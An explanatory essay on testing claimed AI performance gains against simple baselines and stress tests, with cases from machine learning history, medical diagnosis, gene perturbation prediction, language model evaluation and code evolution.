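# Testing claimed AI gains against simple baselines and stress tests

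## What a baseline requirement asks, and how a claim becomes inflated

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a baseline is the alternative that developers or researchers compare with a new system on the same test. Almost every announcement of progress contains such a comparison, stated or implied, and the size of the gain depends on the baseline as well as the new system. Under a baseline requirement, anyone who claims a gain must show it against a simple, carefully built alternative, and then show that it holds when the test changes.

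The size of a claimed gain depends on what the system is compared with. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) presented MAI-DxO, software that coordinates an existing language model as it gathers information about a patient and arrives at a diagnosis. The paper's headline claim was that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The study also tested o3, a language model from OpenAI, without the added software. On its own, o3 reached 78.6% accuracy at an estimated medical cost of $7,850 per case, while MAI-DxO reached 85.5% at $7,184. The fourfold gain over physicians and the gain of about seven percentage points over o3 may both be correct, but o3 alone accounted for most of the improvement over physicians. A reader who wants to know what the coordinating software contributes needs the smaller figure.

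### The parts of a comparison

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which many groups share so that they can compare results. The score is often the percentage of items a system gets right. When a system learns from examples, its builders train it on one set of data, the training set, and hold back another, the test set, to measure it on examples it has not seen. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) explains why with the example of a medical dataset that lists each patient's name. A rule that looks up the name classifies every training example correctly but is no help with a new patient.

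Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when test items, answers or grading rules reach a system before or during the test. Public benchmarks are particularly exposed because developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which can include benchmark questions and answers.

One of Holte's datasets describes 8,124 mushrooms, and the task is to tell the poisonous ones from the harmless ones. Always guessing the more common class is right about 51.8% of the time. A constant answer like this, or any fixed rule with nothing fitted to the data, is a trivial predictor. Holte's program, 1R, is a simple baseline. For each attribute of a mushroom, it builds a rule that assigns each value its most frequent class in the training set. It then keeps the rule that makes the fewest training errors. This one-attribute rule scores 98.4% on the test set. C4, a leading program of the day that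 builds a branching tree of questions, scores 100%.

Measured from the trivial predictor, C4 gains 48.2 points, and the one-attribute rule gains 46.6 of them, or 97%. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, call this share simple baseline strength:

simple baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial predictor's score) ÷ (claimed system's score − trivial predictor's score)

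A value of 0 means the baseline does no better than the trivial predictor, and a value of 1 means it matches the claimed system. Raw scores don't show this. Langley (1988) pointed out that 91% accuracy is unimpressive if the most common class covers 90% of cases, whereas 69% is good if 30% of the labels are wrong.

### The requirement, weak and strong

The requirement has two parts. The claimed system must beat a simple baseline on the same data, and its advantage must survive stress tests, which repeat the comparison with items, inputs or conditions deliberately changed. If S and B are the scores of the system and the baseline on the original test, and S′ and B′ are their scores on the changed test, then S − B and S′ − B′ must both be positive by more than chance would produce. The baseline has to take the changed test too, because harder items lower both scores, so a fall in S alone is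 weak evidence that the gap has closed.

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, ran a comparison of this kind on personal loans from a large British bank. He fitted two classifiers to data on 2,500 early customers to predict who would repay. One was a tree, and the other was linear discriminant analysis, which adds up a customer's details with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold. He then applied both to later customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for 24 months, the bank would have had to wait two years to learn how its first 5,000 customers turned out, and by then the 40,000th was applying. The tree's lead would therefore have begun to fade about when the bank could start using it. This result comes from one bank and one tree, so it doesn't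 show how often such leads fade, but an ordinary test on customers from the same period would have missed the problem.

The requirement can take a weak or a strong form. The weak form requires publishing the baseline's score beside the system's, whichever performs better. The strong form forbids anyone from claiming a gain unless the system beats the baseline. Proposals to make the requirement binding have to specify which form would apply.

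The weak form is easy to follow and leaves the verdict to readers, but a headline can still use the more flattering comparison. The fourfold figure for MAI-DxO does this, even though the study also reports o3's score. The strong form restrains headlines better, but its effect depends heavily on who picks the baseline. Developers could choose one that any system would beat, and critics could block any claim by repeatedly asking for a better one. The blog post *the myth of strong baseline* (2014) describes the complaint that a baseline is not strong enough as a way to kill any paper.

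A model can beat some simple baselines and still perform only about as well as others, as a case from biology shows. GEARS is a deep learning model that predicts how the activity of a cell's genes changes after experimenters alter one or more of them. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, its developers compared it with another deep model and two baselines of their own design, and GEARS outperformed all three. One baseline assumed that nothing changes, and the other spread the effect of an alteration linearly through an inferred network of genes. *Systema* later reported that simple averages performed about as well as GEARS and two other methods in tests on ten datasets. One of these was the average gene activity across all the altered cells, which gives the same prediction whichever gene the experimenters altered.

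Other groups found much the same. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep models, and none of them beat deliberately simple alternatives. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from Pfizer, reported that a simple method outperformed the best deep learning ones. Replacing a baseline that predicts no change with one that predicts the average change is trivial in code, and it was enough to remove most of the apparent advantage.

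### Five sources of inflation

An inflated claim is a reported gain larger than the one a matched comparison on unseen data would show, or a gain credited to the wrong cause. (A matched comparison gives both sides the same data, prompts, tuning effort and computing budget.) Inflation has five main sources:

- A weak baseline, badly tuned or chosen because it is easy to beat, makes an ordinary system look good.
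- Unequal conditions give the claimed system something the baseline lacked, which is what the computer scientist Regina Barzilay was probing when she asked, at a talk that *the myth of strong baseline* recalls, whether any of the baselines had access to the same information as the proposed method (at that point none had).
- Chance produces winners whenever many methods compete on a limited set of items, and Hand warned that the problem grows as a shared collection of datasets becomes more popular.
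- Leakage lets a system reproduce an answer, or play to the grading rules, where the score is supposed to measure skill.
- A test may reward something other than the skill it is meant to measure, as when an average over all altered cells does well at predicting the effect of a particular gene.

A measured result can be accurate even if its explanation is wrong. Cohen (1995), in *The Concept of Control*, part of a textbook on experimental method in AI, describes an example from AIDS vaccine research. British researchers gave four macaques a vaccine made from human cells that had been infected with SIV, a relative of HIV, and then inactivated. Three of the four resisted the live virus. The researchers then gave four other macaques uninfected cells of the same type, and two of those resisted it as well. With so few animals, the difference between three and two doesn't justify crediting the virus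 in the vaccine with any of the protection. The researchers could easily have run this control earlier, but nobody in the field thought the cells were a plausible cause.

### Holte, Cohen and Hand

Mushrooms were one of sixteen datasets, most of them widely used in machine learning at the time, on which Holte compared 1R with C4. He trained both on a random two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the remaining third, and averaged the results over 25 repetitions. 1R's one-attribute rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. Much of that gap came from two datasets, on chess endgames and soybean diseases. On the other fourteen, the average gap was 3.1 points. Holte concluded that a complex rule must justify its complexity by being correspondingly more accurate, which comes close to the strong form. He also considered the objection that the datasets were unusually easy.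 After looking into their histories, he judged nine of the sixteen to be typical, or very likely typical, of real problems. 1R did worst on the two datasets that may have been engineered to be easy.

*Bounding Performance* (Cohen, 1995) uses Holte's result to advise anyone with a new algorithm to compare it with a simpler program. If the algorithm scores 86%, its inventor can't tell how much the new idea contributed without such a comparison. Holte's rules average about 84%, so the idea adds perhaps two or three points.

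The advice is sound, but the arithmetic needs a correction. Cohen took the 84% from 1R*, a variant that Holte built only to find an upper limit. 1R* picks whichever rule scores best on the test set, and this leakage inflates the baseline, which can hide a real gain. 1R, which chooses its rule without using the test set, averages about 80%, so the new idea improves accuracy by nearly six points.

Hand made the case more generally by comparing linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, with the best result he could find in the literature for each of ten randomly selected datasets. The old method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best result's improvement over always guessing the most common class, a ratio calculated in the same way as simple baseline strength. He attributed this to diminishing returns. If a first simple model cuts the error rate from m₀ to m₁, all later models together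 can remove at most m₁ − m_b, where m_b is the error rate of the best possible rule. The remaining gains are small, and small differences are the most likely to vanish when the population shifts or someone redefines the classes. Hand also expected a bias toward new methods, because inventors often run the comparisons and know best how to get good results from their own methods.

Recovering a high proportion of the improvement can mislead, though, a point Hand credits to the statistician Willi Sauerbrei. On one of the ten datasets, the linear method recovered 91% of the improvement but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%), a difference that matters to anyone who bears the consequences of each error. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that the evidence for new methods is often suspect at first, but replied that overhyped methods sometimes represent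 important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, maintained that progress is smaller than people imagine, but allowed that the ratio of error rates might be the sensible measure for a stable problem such as reading zip codes.

Ellington and colleagues had a language model write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from recent papers in leading science journals. Median simple baseline strength was 95.5%. The typical baseline matched or beat the published system on 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the published system's advantage on six. All the tasks come from studies with public data, and the language model could usually read the published score in the task documentation, so I would not generalize these figures to AI claims as a whole.

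### What a loss does not prove

A system that loses to the baseline on a test has shown no gain there, but it may still be worth using, most obviously because it is cheaper. At its economical setting, MAI-DxO scored 79.9%, about the same as plain o3, but cost $2,397 per case, less than a third as much. Comparing only accuracy would miss this saving, which is the main benefit.

A claim may also be broader than its evidence. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, follow Cohen's advice and find that very small programs can rival elaborate ones on tables of software-engineering data. They do not expect the finding to transfer to translation, writing code, vision or speech. A system's gain can also vary widely between datasets. On Holte's breast cancer data, C4, which builds decision trees, beat the one-attribute rule by 72.0% to 68.7%, a gain that hardly seems to justify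 the added complexity. On the chess endgames, it won by 99.2% to 67.6%.

Sometimes a test leaves little room for improvement. Cohen's *Ceiling and Floor Effects* describes a simulator in which bulldozers take about 20 hours on average to contain a forest fire. A new scheduling algorithm saves only 30 minutes, but that is half of what any scheduler could save, because travel, digging and the other steps that involve no scheduling take a total of 19 hours.

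The results for the gene models may turn out to depend on the choice of measure. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that simple linear baselines match or beat the large models on many benchmarks, but it also cites newer work with measures on which the large models do better, and it leaves the question open.

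## Choosing a baseline that is simple and strong

Each baseline tests one explanation of a high score. A baseline that always gives the same answer tests whether the score merely reflects how common each answer is, but it can't show whether a program that uses much less compute would have done as well. Anyone checking a claimed gain therefore needs several baselines, and the gain worth reporting is the one over the strongest simple baseline.

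### The ladder of baselines

The trivial predictor belongs at the bottom because some scores are high even without a fitted model. One of the 36 tasks that Ellington and colleagues collected is to predict how chemicals change gene activity. The published deep learning model's predictions have a correlation of 0.97 with the measurements, but a trivial predictor already reaches 0.86. A task can also have several trivial predictors, like the no-change and average predictions for the gene models.

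A stronger baseline is a model that receives only part of the input. On a multiple-choice test, the tester can show the model the answer options without the question. With four options, guessing gives 25%. Suppose the model scores 45%, perhaps because the right option tends to be the longest or because the test item was in its training data. If a system then scores 60% on the full test, only 15 of its 35 points above guessing come from using the questions.

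Biologists also use simple baselines when testing predictions of whether one gene responds when experimenters alter another. Sun, Zhu and Chen, in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, evaluated a baseline that predicts each gene's most common outcome, whichever gene the experimenters altered. It was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data, which suggests that the curation had created much of the pattern the baseline relied on. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) checks language models against a similar baseline, which predicts from how often each gene responded in the example data and ignores the drug or genetic change. This check is useful because those frequencies alone can produce a high overall score.

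A hand-written rule is what an expert might try before building a model. To predict the effect of altering two genes at once, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added up the effects of altering each one alone:

predicted activity = activity with gene A altered + activity with gene B altered − activity in unaltered cells

This additive rule uses no data on pairs. If it matches a model trained on pairs, the model's overall score is no evidence that it has learned how genes interact.

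The next baselines to try are conventional fitted models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A tree ensemble combines many small decision trees, and in the "boosted" version each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. These baselines test whether a deep network finds anything an older method would miss. Ellington and colleagues cite several fields in which deep networks often didn't. In long-term forecasting, one-layer linear models outperformed the Transformers tested (networks of the type behind current language models) on nine datasets. Across 45 tabular datasets, tree-based methods outperformed neural networks on medium-sized data, even after extensive tuning. Simpler methods could often outperform six of seven reproducible neural recommendation systems.

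A conventional model can also use the same kinds of information as the new system. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* compares its deep model with CatBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, and gives CatBoost numerical descriptions of genes from databases and other pretrained models. If CatBoost does well with these descriptions, the good results come from the information in them, and the new architecture has added little.

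When a system is built around a language model, the obvious baseline is the same version of that model with a plain prompt that contains only the task and the answer format. This comparison prevents developers from crediting their software with what the model could already do. The study of MAI-DxO used o3 in this way.

Many such systems call the model dozens of times per question, though, and repetition alone can raise a score. The tester can check for this by asking the plain model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent across attempts, a majority of three attempts is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, a gain of 14 points from repetition alone. The gain disappears if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and voting lowers accuracy on questions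 the model usually gets wrong, so the tester has to run the vote rather than calculate its effect. Voting also needs answers that can be counted as identical, such as a letter, a number or a diagnosis.

Human performance comes at the top and serves a different purpose. It helps people interpret a score but, as the fourfold figure for MAI-DxO showed, does little to show which part of a system produced the gain. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of large AI models and judged most of the comparisons not very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people or gave people and AI systems effectively different tasks. The paper offers a checklist for designing, running and reporting such comparisons, drawn from research on measurement in fields such as psychology and economics.

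A human baseline from a small group is unreliable because one person can shift the average so much. In a group of five, replacing someone who scores 60% with someone who scores 90% raises the baseline by six points, which is more than many claimed gains. A claim of "superhuman" performance also needs to specify who was tested and how much time they had, because a model that beats paid volunteers given ten minutes per question may still lose to specialists given a day.

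### What "simple" and "transparent" can mean

One way to define simplicity is to count what the baseline has to learn. The linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describes each gene with ten numbers and each alteration with ten more, both obtained by compressing the training data. It then fits a ten-by-ten table of weights to connect them:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Here Y is the gene activity to be predicted, G and P contain the descriptions of genes and alterations, W contains the hundred weights, and b is each gene's average activity. A formula gives W directly, without the random starting point and long training of a deep network.

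Simplicity can also mean a limit on resources, such as half an hour on an ordinary computer. This limit is easy to enforce, but it doesn't restrict which methods run within it. Another approach is to exclude a type of method, as *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* does in its title. The paper contrasts its method with large pretrained models that are powerful but resource-intensive.

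A good baseline lacks the ingredient that supposedly produced the gain and keeps everything else, so the choice depends on the claim. If developers say their model has learned how genes interact, the right baseline is the additive rule, because it can't represent an interaction. If they credit a team of cooperating agents, the right baseline is one agent with the same tools. A baseline can be quite complicated in other respects and still test the claim, although extra parts make it harder for an outsider to check.

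A baseline is transparent if outsiders can read, rebuild and rerun it. To do that, they need the code, the split between training and test data, the settings and the software versions. Ellington and colleagues fixed the versions of 183 software packages and kept the transcript, scripts, predictions and scores from each attempt. A rebuilt environment would still match theirs only in the parts they fixed.

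A plainly prompted language model has few parts, but nobody can read its weights the way they can read a rule, and its provider may withdraw it. It still works as a baseline for a system that contains the same model, because both use the same unreadable weights. The tester can make everything else open to inspection by publishing the prompt, the model version, the sampling settings and every raw answer. Outsiders can then at least rescore the answers if the model is withdrawn.

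### How much of the gain the baseline recovers

Suppose a trivial predictor scores 0.50 on a test, a simple baseline 0.78 and the claimed system 0.80. Simple baseline strength, the share of the system's advantage that the baseline recovers, is then:

(0.78 − 0.50) ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.28 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 93%

The claimed system adds the other 7%, or two points. The formula also works for error rates and other measures where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

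The result depends on the choice of trivial predictor. If always giving the most common answer would score 0.70, then 0.50 was too low a starting point, and the simple baseline's strength is only 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 80%. A poor trivial predictor makes the simple baseline look stronger than it is, provided the claimed system scores higher than the simple baseline.

The ratio becomes unstable when the claimed system barely beats the trivial predictor. Suppose the claimed system scores 0.52 and the trivial predictor scores 0.50. A baseline at 0.51 then has a strength of 50%, one at 0.53 has 150%, and one at 0.49 has −50%. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, a score near 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.016, so chance alone could produce any of these values. If the claimed system is no better than the trivial predictor, which Ellington and colleagues assume doesn't happen, the ratio has no useful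 meaning.

Two of their tasks show a milder version of this. Both use a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A published model scores 0.95 at finding sites where a protein undergoes a certain chemical change, while another model scores 0.66 at finding the parts of a protein that shift between shapes. Raising the baseline's score by 0.01 raises its strength by about two percentage points on the chemical task and about six on the shape task.

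A very large denominator can also make the ratio misleading. When predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor has a typical error of 11.2 and the published model has one of 0.25. A baseline with a strength of 95.5% would have an error of about 0.75, almost three times the published model's. The three raw scores should therefore always appear beside the ratio.

### Baselines written by a language model

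Peer reviewers rarely have enough time to build a strong baseline. Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could build one. They drew 36 tasks across eight scientific fields from open-access articles that each proposed a deep learning method. The articles appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026.

For each task, Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, worked in a sealed computing environment with the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers. It had to write one script and run it once, within 30 minutes, on four processors and without internet access. A separate program outside the environment graded the predictions. Claude made five independent attempts at each task, and the task's result was the median of the scored attempts.

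Mean strength across tasks was 85.7%, below the median of 95.5% because a few tasks went badly. On the six tasks where Claude recovered less than half of the published model's advantage, the inputs were raw sequences, strings describing a structure, or atomic coordinates. But Claude did well on several other tasks with similar inputs, so the type of input can't be the whole explanation.

The headline figures exclude 23 of the 180 attempts, in which the script crashed before writing any predictions. Counting these as zeros lowers the mean to 79.6% and doesn't change the median. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to learn how good a simple baseline can be, since a person would fix the bug and try again, but they do matter for judging how reliable the tool is.

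A larger weakness is that the study compares new baselines with published scores instead of rerunning the deep models. The deep models' developers may have had more computing power and more time for tuning. On 13 tasks, the original study tested its model on several splits of the data but reported a single number, while Claude's score comes from one split. A matched comparison could therefore reverse a close result. The 12 tasks on which the baseline matched or beat the published model are worth rechecking, but these results don't establish that the published claims were inflated.

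Claude also read the documentation in every attempt, and for at least 23 of the 36 tasks it included the published score. Knowing that score doesn't reveal the test answers, and a single run gave Claude little chance to exploit it. The instructions in the documentation may matter more. On a task of predicting finger forces from nerve signals, strength was 101% when the documentation included advice to build a separate model for each subject and direction of movement. In a related experiment without that advice, it was 15%.

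The baselines weren't always simple, either. The prompt specified only a "reasonable" model, and the time and hardware limits were supposed to keep it modest. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. A network that trains in half an hour on four processors takes little compute, but it is much harder to inspect than a one-attribute rule. For a strict test, the results should list the best rule, linear model or tree ensemble separately.

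The researchers banned pretrained weights, the stored parameters of models that someone has already trained, because such models may have been trained on the test items. The ban protects the baseline from one kind of leakage, but if a published system relies on pretrained weights, some of the gap between it and the baseline may come from the pretraining rather than the proposed method. The ban also can't remove what Claude learned in its own training, which may include the original papers or datasets.

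A further experiment gives some idea of how much that matters. On nine tasks, four of them from the main set, the researchers took away the paper, then the training data, then the test inputs:

| What Claude received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper, all training data | 88% |
| Abstract, all training data | 83% |
| No paper text, all training data | 82% |
| Abstract, half of the training data | 80% |
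| Abstract, a tenth of the training data | 62% |
| Abstract and test inputs, no training data | 17% |
| Abstract only | 0% |

If Claude had memorized the test answers, it could have written them down without any training data. A strength of 17% suggests that it mostly couldn't, and some of that 17% may come from general scientific knowledge, such as a known physical relationship. The experiment can't rule out subtler help, such as remembering which methods worked well on a particular dataset, but it suggests that anyone building a baseline needs the data far more than the paper.

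Extra time helped less. On the same nine tasks, a single attempt had a mean strength of 88% whether the time limit was 30 or 150 minutes. Five hours of repeated revision reached 96%, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

### The dispute over gene prediction

A simple baseline can also win because the metric favors it. Biologists have argued about this since simple baselines began to match deep learning models at predicting the effects of altering genes.

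Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used measurements from a leukemia cell line in which experimenters had boosted 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They trained seven deep models on the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five different divisions of the data. Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule. That rule can't predict interactions, so the researchers tested interactions separately, and no model detected them better than a baseline that predicts no change. For most genes, three of the models gave the same prediction regardless of which genes had been boosted.

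They then tested alterations that were missing from the training data. None of the models suited to this task consistently beat the average or the linear model. The most accurate method was another linear model, which used descriptions of the alterations taken from a similar experiment on a different cell line. Pretraining on experiments that altered genes therefore helped, while pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells added little. The researchers had asked the developers of the deep models to review their code, which makes a careless setup less likely. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

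*PerturBench* (2024) objected that this and similar studies relied on squared error alone. That objection no longer applies to the published version of this study, which reports the same overall result for a correlation measure and for several selections of genes. But the usual correlation measure also has problems.

*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traced the success of the average to two flaws in common measures. One affects correlations between predicted and actual changes relative to unaltered "control" cells. If almost any alteration stresses a cell, all altered cells differ from the controls in the same way. The average captures this shared difference, so it can score well without any information about a particular gene. In 10,000 simulated datasets, the average scored higher the more the controls differed from altered cells in general.

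The other flaw affects squared error and arises because most genes don't respond to any given alteration. Suppose experimenters measure 5,000 genes and 50 of them change by one unit. Predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 0.01. A model that predicts all 50 changes exactly but is off by 0.15 on every other gene has an error of 0.022, more than twice as high.

Mejia and colleagues propose measuring changes relative to the average of all altered cells and giving more weight to genes that respond distinctively to the alteration in question. Their weighted error is Σ wᵢ(observedᵢ − predictedᵢ)², where wᵢ is the weight of gene i and the weights add up to one. They also set an upper reference point by splitting the cells with a given alteration in half and using one half to predict the other. A model that matches this reference point has errors no larger than the variation in the experiment.

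Miller and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to 14 datasets and 13 measures in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. On measures that reliably separated good predictions from uninformative ones, deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive rule. Both papers come largely from Shift Bioscience, which presented the results as evidence that such models can help to find drug targets. The company has an interest in the answer, but the flaws it describes are real. *Systema*, from academic groups, also found that shared differences inflate the usual scores. In one dataset, 46% of altered cells were in a particular phase of the cell cycle, against 25% of the controls. But *Systema* concluded that predicting new alterations is harder than the standard scores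 suggest, with only partial success for groups of related genes.

Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) responded in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that every alternative has drawbacks. Scoring only the genes that respond most leaves out all the negative examples. In the 5,000-gene example, a model that predicts a one-unit change in every gene would get a perfect score on the 50 that changed. The weights used by Mejia and colleagues reduce this problem because other genes still count, but squaring the weights makes the small ones even smaller. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze also noted that if changes are measured from the average of all altered cells, it is unclear what a good baseline would be.

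On the new correlation-like measure, predicting the average can't score above zero, whatever the data. This is reasonable if the purpose is to learn what distinguishes one alteration from another, but it makes the average a trivial baseline again, one that any model should at least beat. The stronger baselines are then those that use the identity of the altered gene, such as the additive rule, a linear model, or the known response to the most similar alteration.

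Deep models have a mixed record against simple baselines. *The Delta Gap* (2026) scored predicted changes on a large public dataset and found that a trivial linear baseline outperformed all the deep variants it tested, at least one of which was a simplified version. *OCCAM* (2026) introduces a deep model that ranked first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 when the comparisons included four simple baselines. The model was better than all the others, including the baselines, at telling alterations apart. On one cell line, however, all five deep models had at least ten times as much error in predicting the level of gene activity as the average of the control cells.

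Averages over a whole test may hide where deep models help. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* calculated how much of the predictable signal a simple baseline captures for each alteration in nine datasets. The baseline captured nearly all of it in about 40% of cases and did poorly in 30%. In the cases where it did poorly, deep models were better at identifying which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response. This finding is more useful than a single winner, but cases selected because a baseline did badly will favor almost any competitor, partly through luck. Researchers should therefore select the cases with one set of measurements and score the models on another.

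A tester can check the measure before comparing any models. *AmbiModBench* (2026) starts with the average response and gradually mixes in the response from a repeat of the real experiment. A sound measure should improve as the share of real signal grows. The benchmark also shuffles the genes, which should ruin the score, but shuffling doesn't affect some measures because they compare only the overall spread of values, regardless of which gene each value belongs to.

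Such a check can rule out a bad measure, but it can't settle which good one to use. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) found that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of models that predict responses to new drugs. It used a contest's official measure so that its researchers couldn't pick a favorable one. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* concluded that no single score can summarize performance. The evidence so far supports the claim that some deep models beat uninformative baselines when the measure rewards effects specific to one alteration, but not yet that they reliably beat good simple baselines.

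## Giving both sides the same data, prompts and budget

A well-chosen baseline can still lose because it ran under worse conditions. The safest way to rule this out is for one tester to run both sides in the same setup. Copying the baseline's score from a paper or leaderboard takes less work, but that score depends on conditions somebody else chose.

The developers of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small language model trained for mathematics, reported that it scored 43.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 30 questions. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports 40.2% for the same model, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 38.5%, although both scores are averages over 32 attempts at each question. A new model that scores 41% would therefore look better than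 DeepScaleR when compared with either paper's figure, but worse when compared with the developers' figure.

Copied scores, and scores from systems the tester ran under different conditions, can still serve as reference points if the paper labels them that way and doesn't calculate the gain from them. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates reference scores from matched baselines. It introduces AiScientist, a team of agents that tries to replicate machine-learning papers, and compares it with two simpler agents. In each comparison, all three used the same language model, one graphics processor and up to 24 hours per paper. AiScientist beat the better of the two simpler agents by 9.9 points with one language model and by 11.2 points with another. It also beat Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by 4.3 points, but Codex ran on a different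 model, and the paper presents its score only as a reference.

Even the matched part of that comparison wasn't equal in cost. With the language model GLM-5, AiScientist cost $12.20 per paper and the better baseline cost $4.90. But the other baseline cost $54.90 and scored no higher than the cheaper one, so spending alone probably doesn't explain AiScientist's lead, which seems to come from its more complicated design.

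### What has to be equal

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Training data | List every dataset and pretrained model each side used. Give the baseline anything it lacked, or take it away from the claimed system. |
| Test items | Compare the item numbers and the benchmark version. Count items that either side skipped. |
| Prompt knowledge | Publish both prompts. Rerun each side with the other's hints, and with none. |
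| Harness | Run both sides with the same tools, memory, time limits and hardware. |
| Answer parsing | Use one program to extract answers. Read a sample of the answers it marked wrong, and count blanks on both sides. |
| Sampling settings | Log the model version, provider, randomness setting and length limit. Count answers that were cut off. |
| Tuning effort | Keep a record of every configuration tried on each side, including the discarded ones. |
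| Attempts | Count the tries per item, and use the same rule to choose among them. |
| Cost | Add up money, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and time from the logs. |

Even small differences in test data are worth checking because they can change a comparison by a few points. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmarks, notes in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI once tested two models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of technical difficulties. If a model solves 70% of the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%. In that case, a rival tested on all 500 problems would be at a disadvantage of up to about three points.

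Blank answers can distort a comparison in a similar way. Tu and colleagues compared Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason. The original left 2,492 factual questions without a usable answer, and the trained version left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. If blanks counted as errors, the trained version would appear to know more, when it had mostly learned to guess more often.

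The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI sent the same questions to several open models through different hosts and found that some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. One host didn't receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same result. The tester should therefore check the raw responses as well as the request settings.

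Equal treatment doesn't always require identical settings. If one model's developers recommend some randomness in its answers and another's recommend none, forcing the same value on both will handicap one of them. A fairer comparison gives each side its recommended settings, or lets each try the same number of alternatives on data outside the test. Tuning effort is the hardest condition to verify, because developers may have spent months adjusting their own system before anyone started recording that work.

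### Code evolution against repeated sampling

A study of "code evolution" enforced most of this list. In code evolution, a language model writes programs, a scoring program grades them, and the model modifies or combines earlier programs to produce better ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach to improve several known results in mathematics. Such systems may have thousands of lines of code and many adjustable parts, and their developers have seldom compared them with simpler alternatives.

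Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, built two. The simpler one, random sampling, works like this:

1. Give the language model a description of the problem and ask for a program that solves it.
2. Repeat the same request up to 2,000 times, without mentioning earlier attempts.
3. Run all the programs and keep the best result.

The other baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, lets the model see some earlier work:

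1. Ask for 20 programs and run them.
2. Pick three at random from those that ran successfully, whatever their scores.
3. Add these three programs and their scores to the prompt, and ask for a new program. Repeat this, with a fresh random pick each time, to produce another 20.
4. Continue for ten generations, then start again from nothing, for up to six rounds in all.

The central idea of evolution is to build on the best programs, and neither baseline does this deliberately. Random sampling has no settings of its own, sequential sampling has three, and a typical code-evolution system has tens.

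AlphaEvolve isn't public, so the researchers compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. They used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and allowed each method $20 per problem. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little mathematical advice. ShinkaEvolve was not competitive at its default settings, so the researchers adjusted it with help from its lead developer.

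Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. All three methods tied on two of these problems. On the other seven, sequential sampling won four and lost three against ShinkaEvolve, while random sampling won two and lost five. These results support "about as good" for sequential sampling, but random sampling did somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve.

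Some of the baselines' wins don't mean much. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions. Both baselines found an arrangement of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, but mathematicians already knew of one with 592.

Another weakness of the study is that it ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem. Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, so repeats would have been expensive, but a lucky or unlucky run could have changed several of the nine results. The baselines' uncertainty is easier to estimate because reshuffling their many independent samples can imitate new runs.

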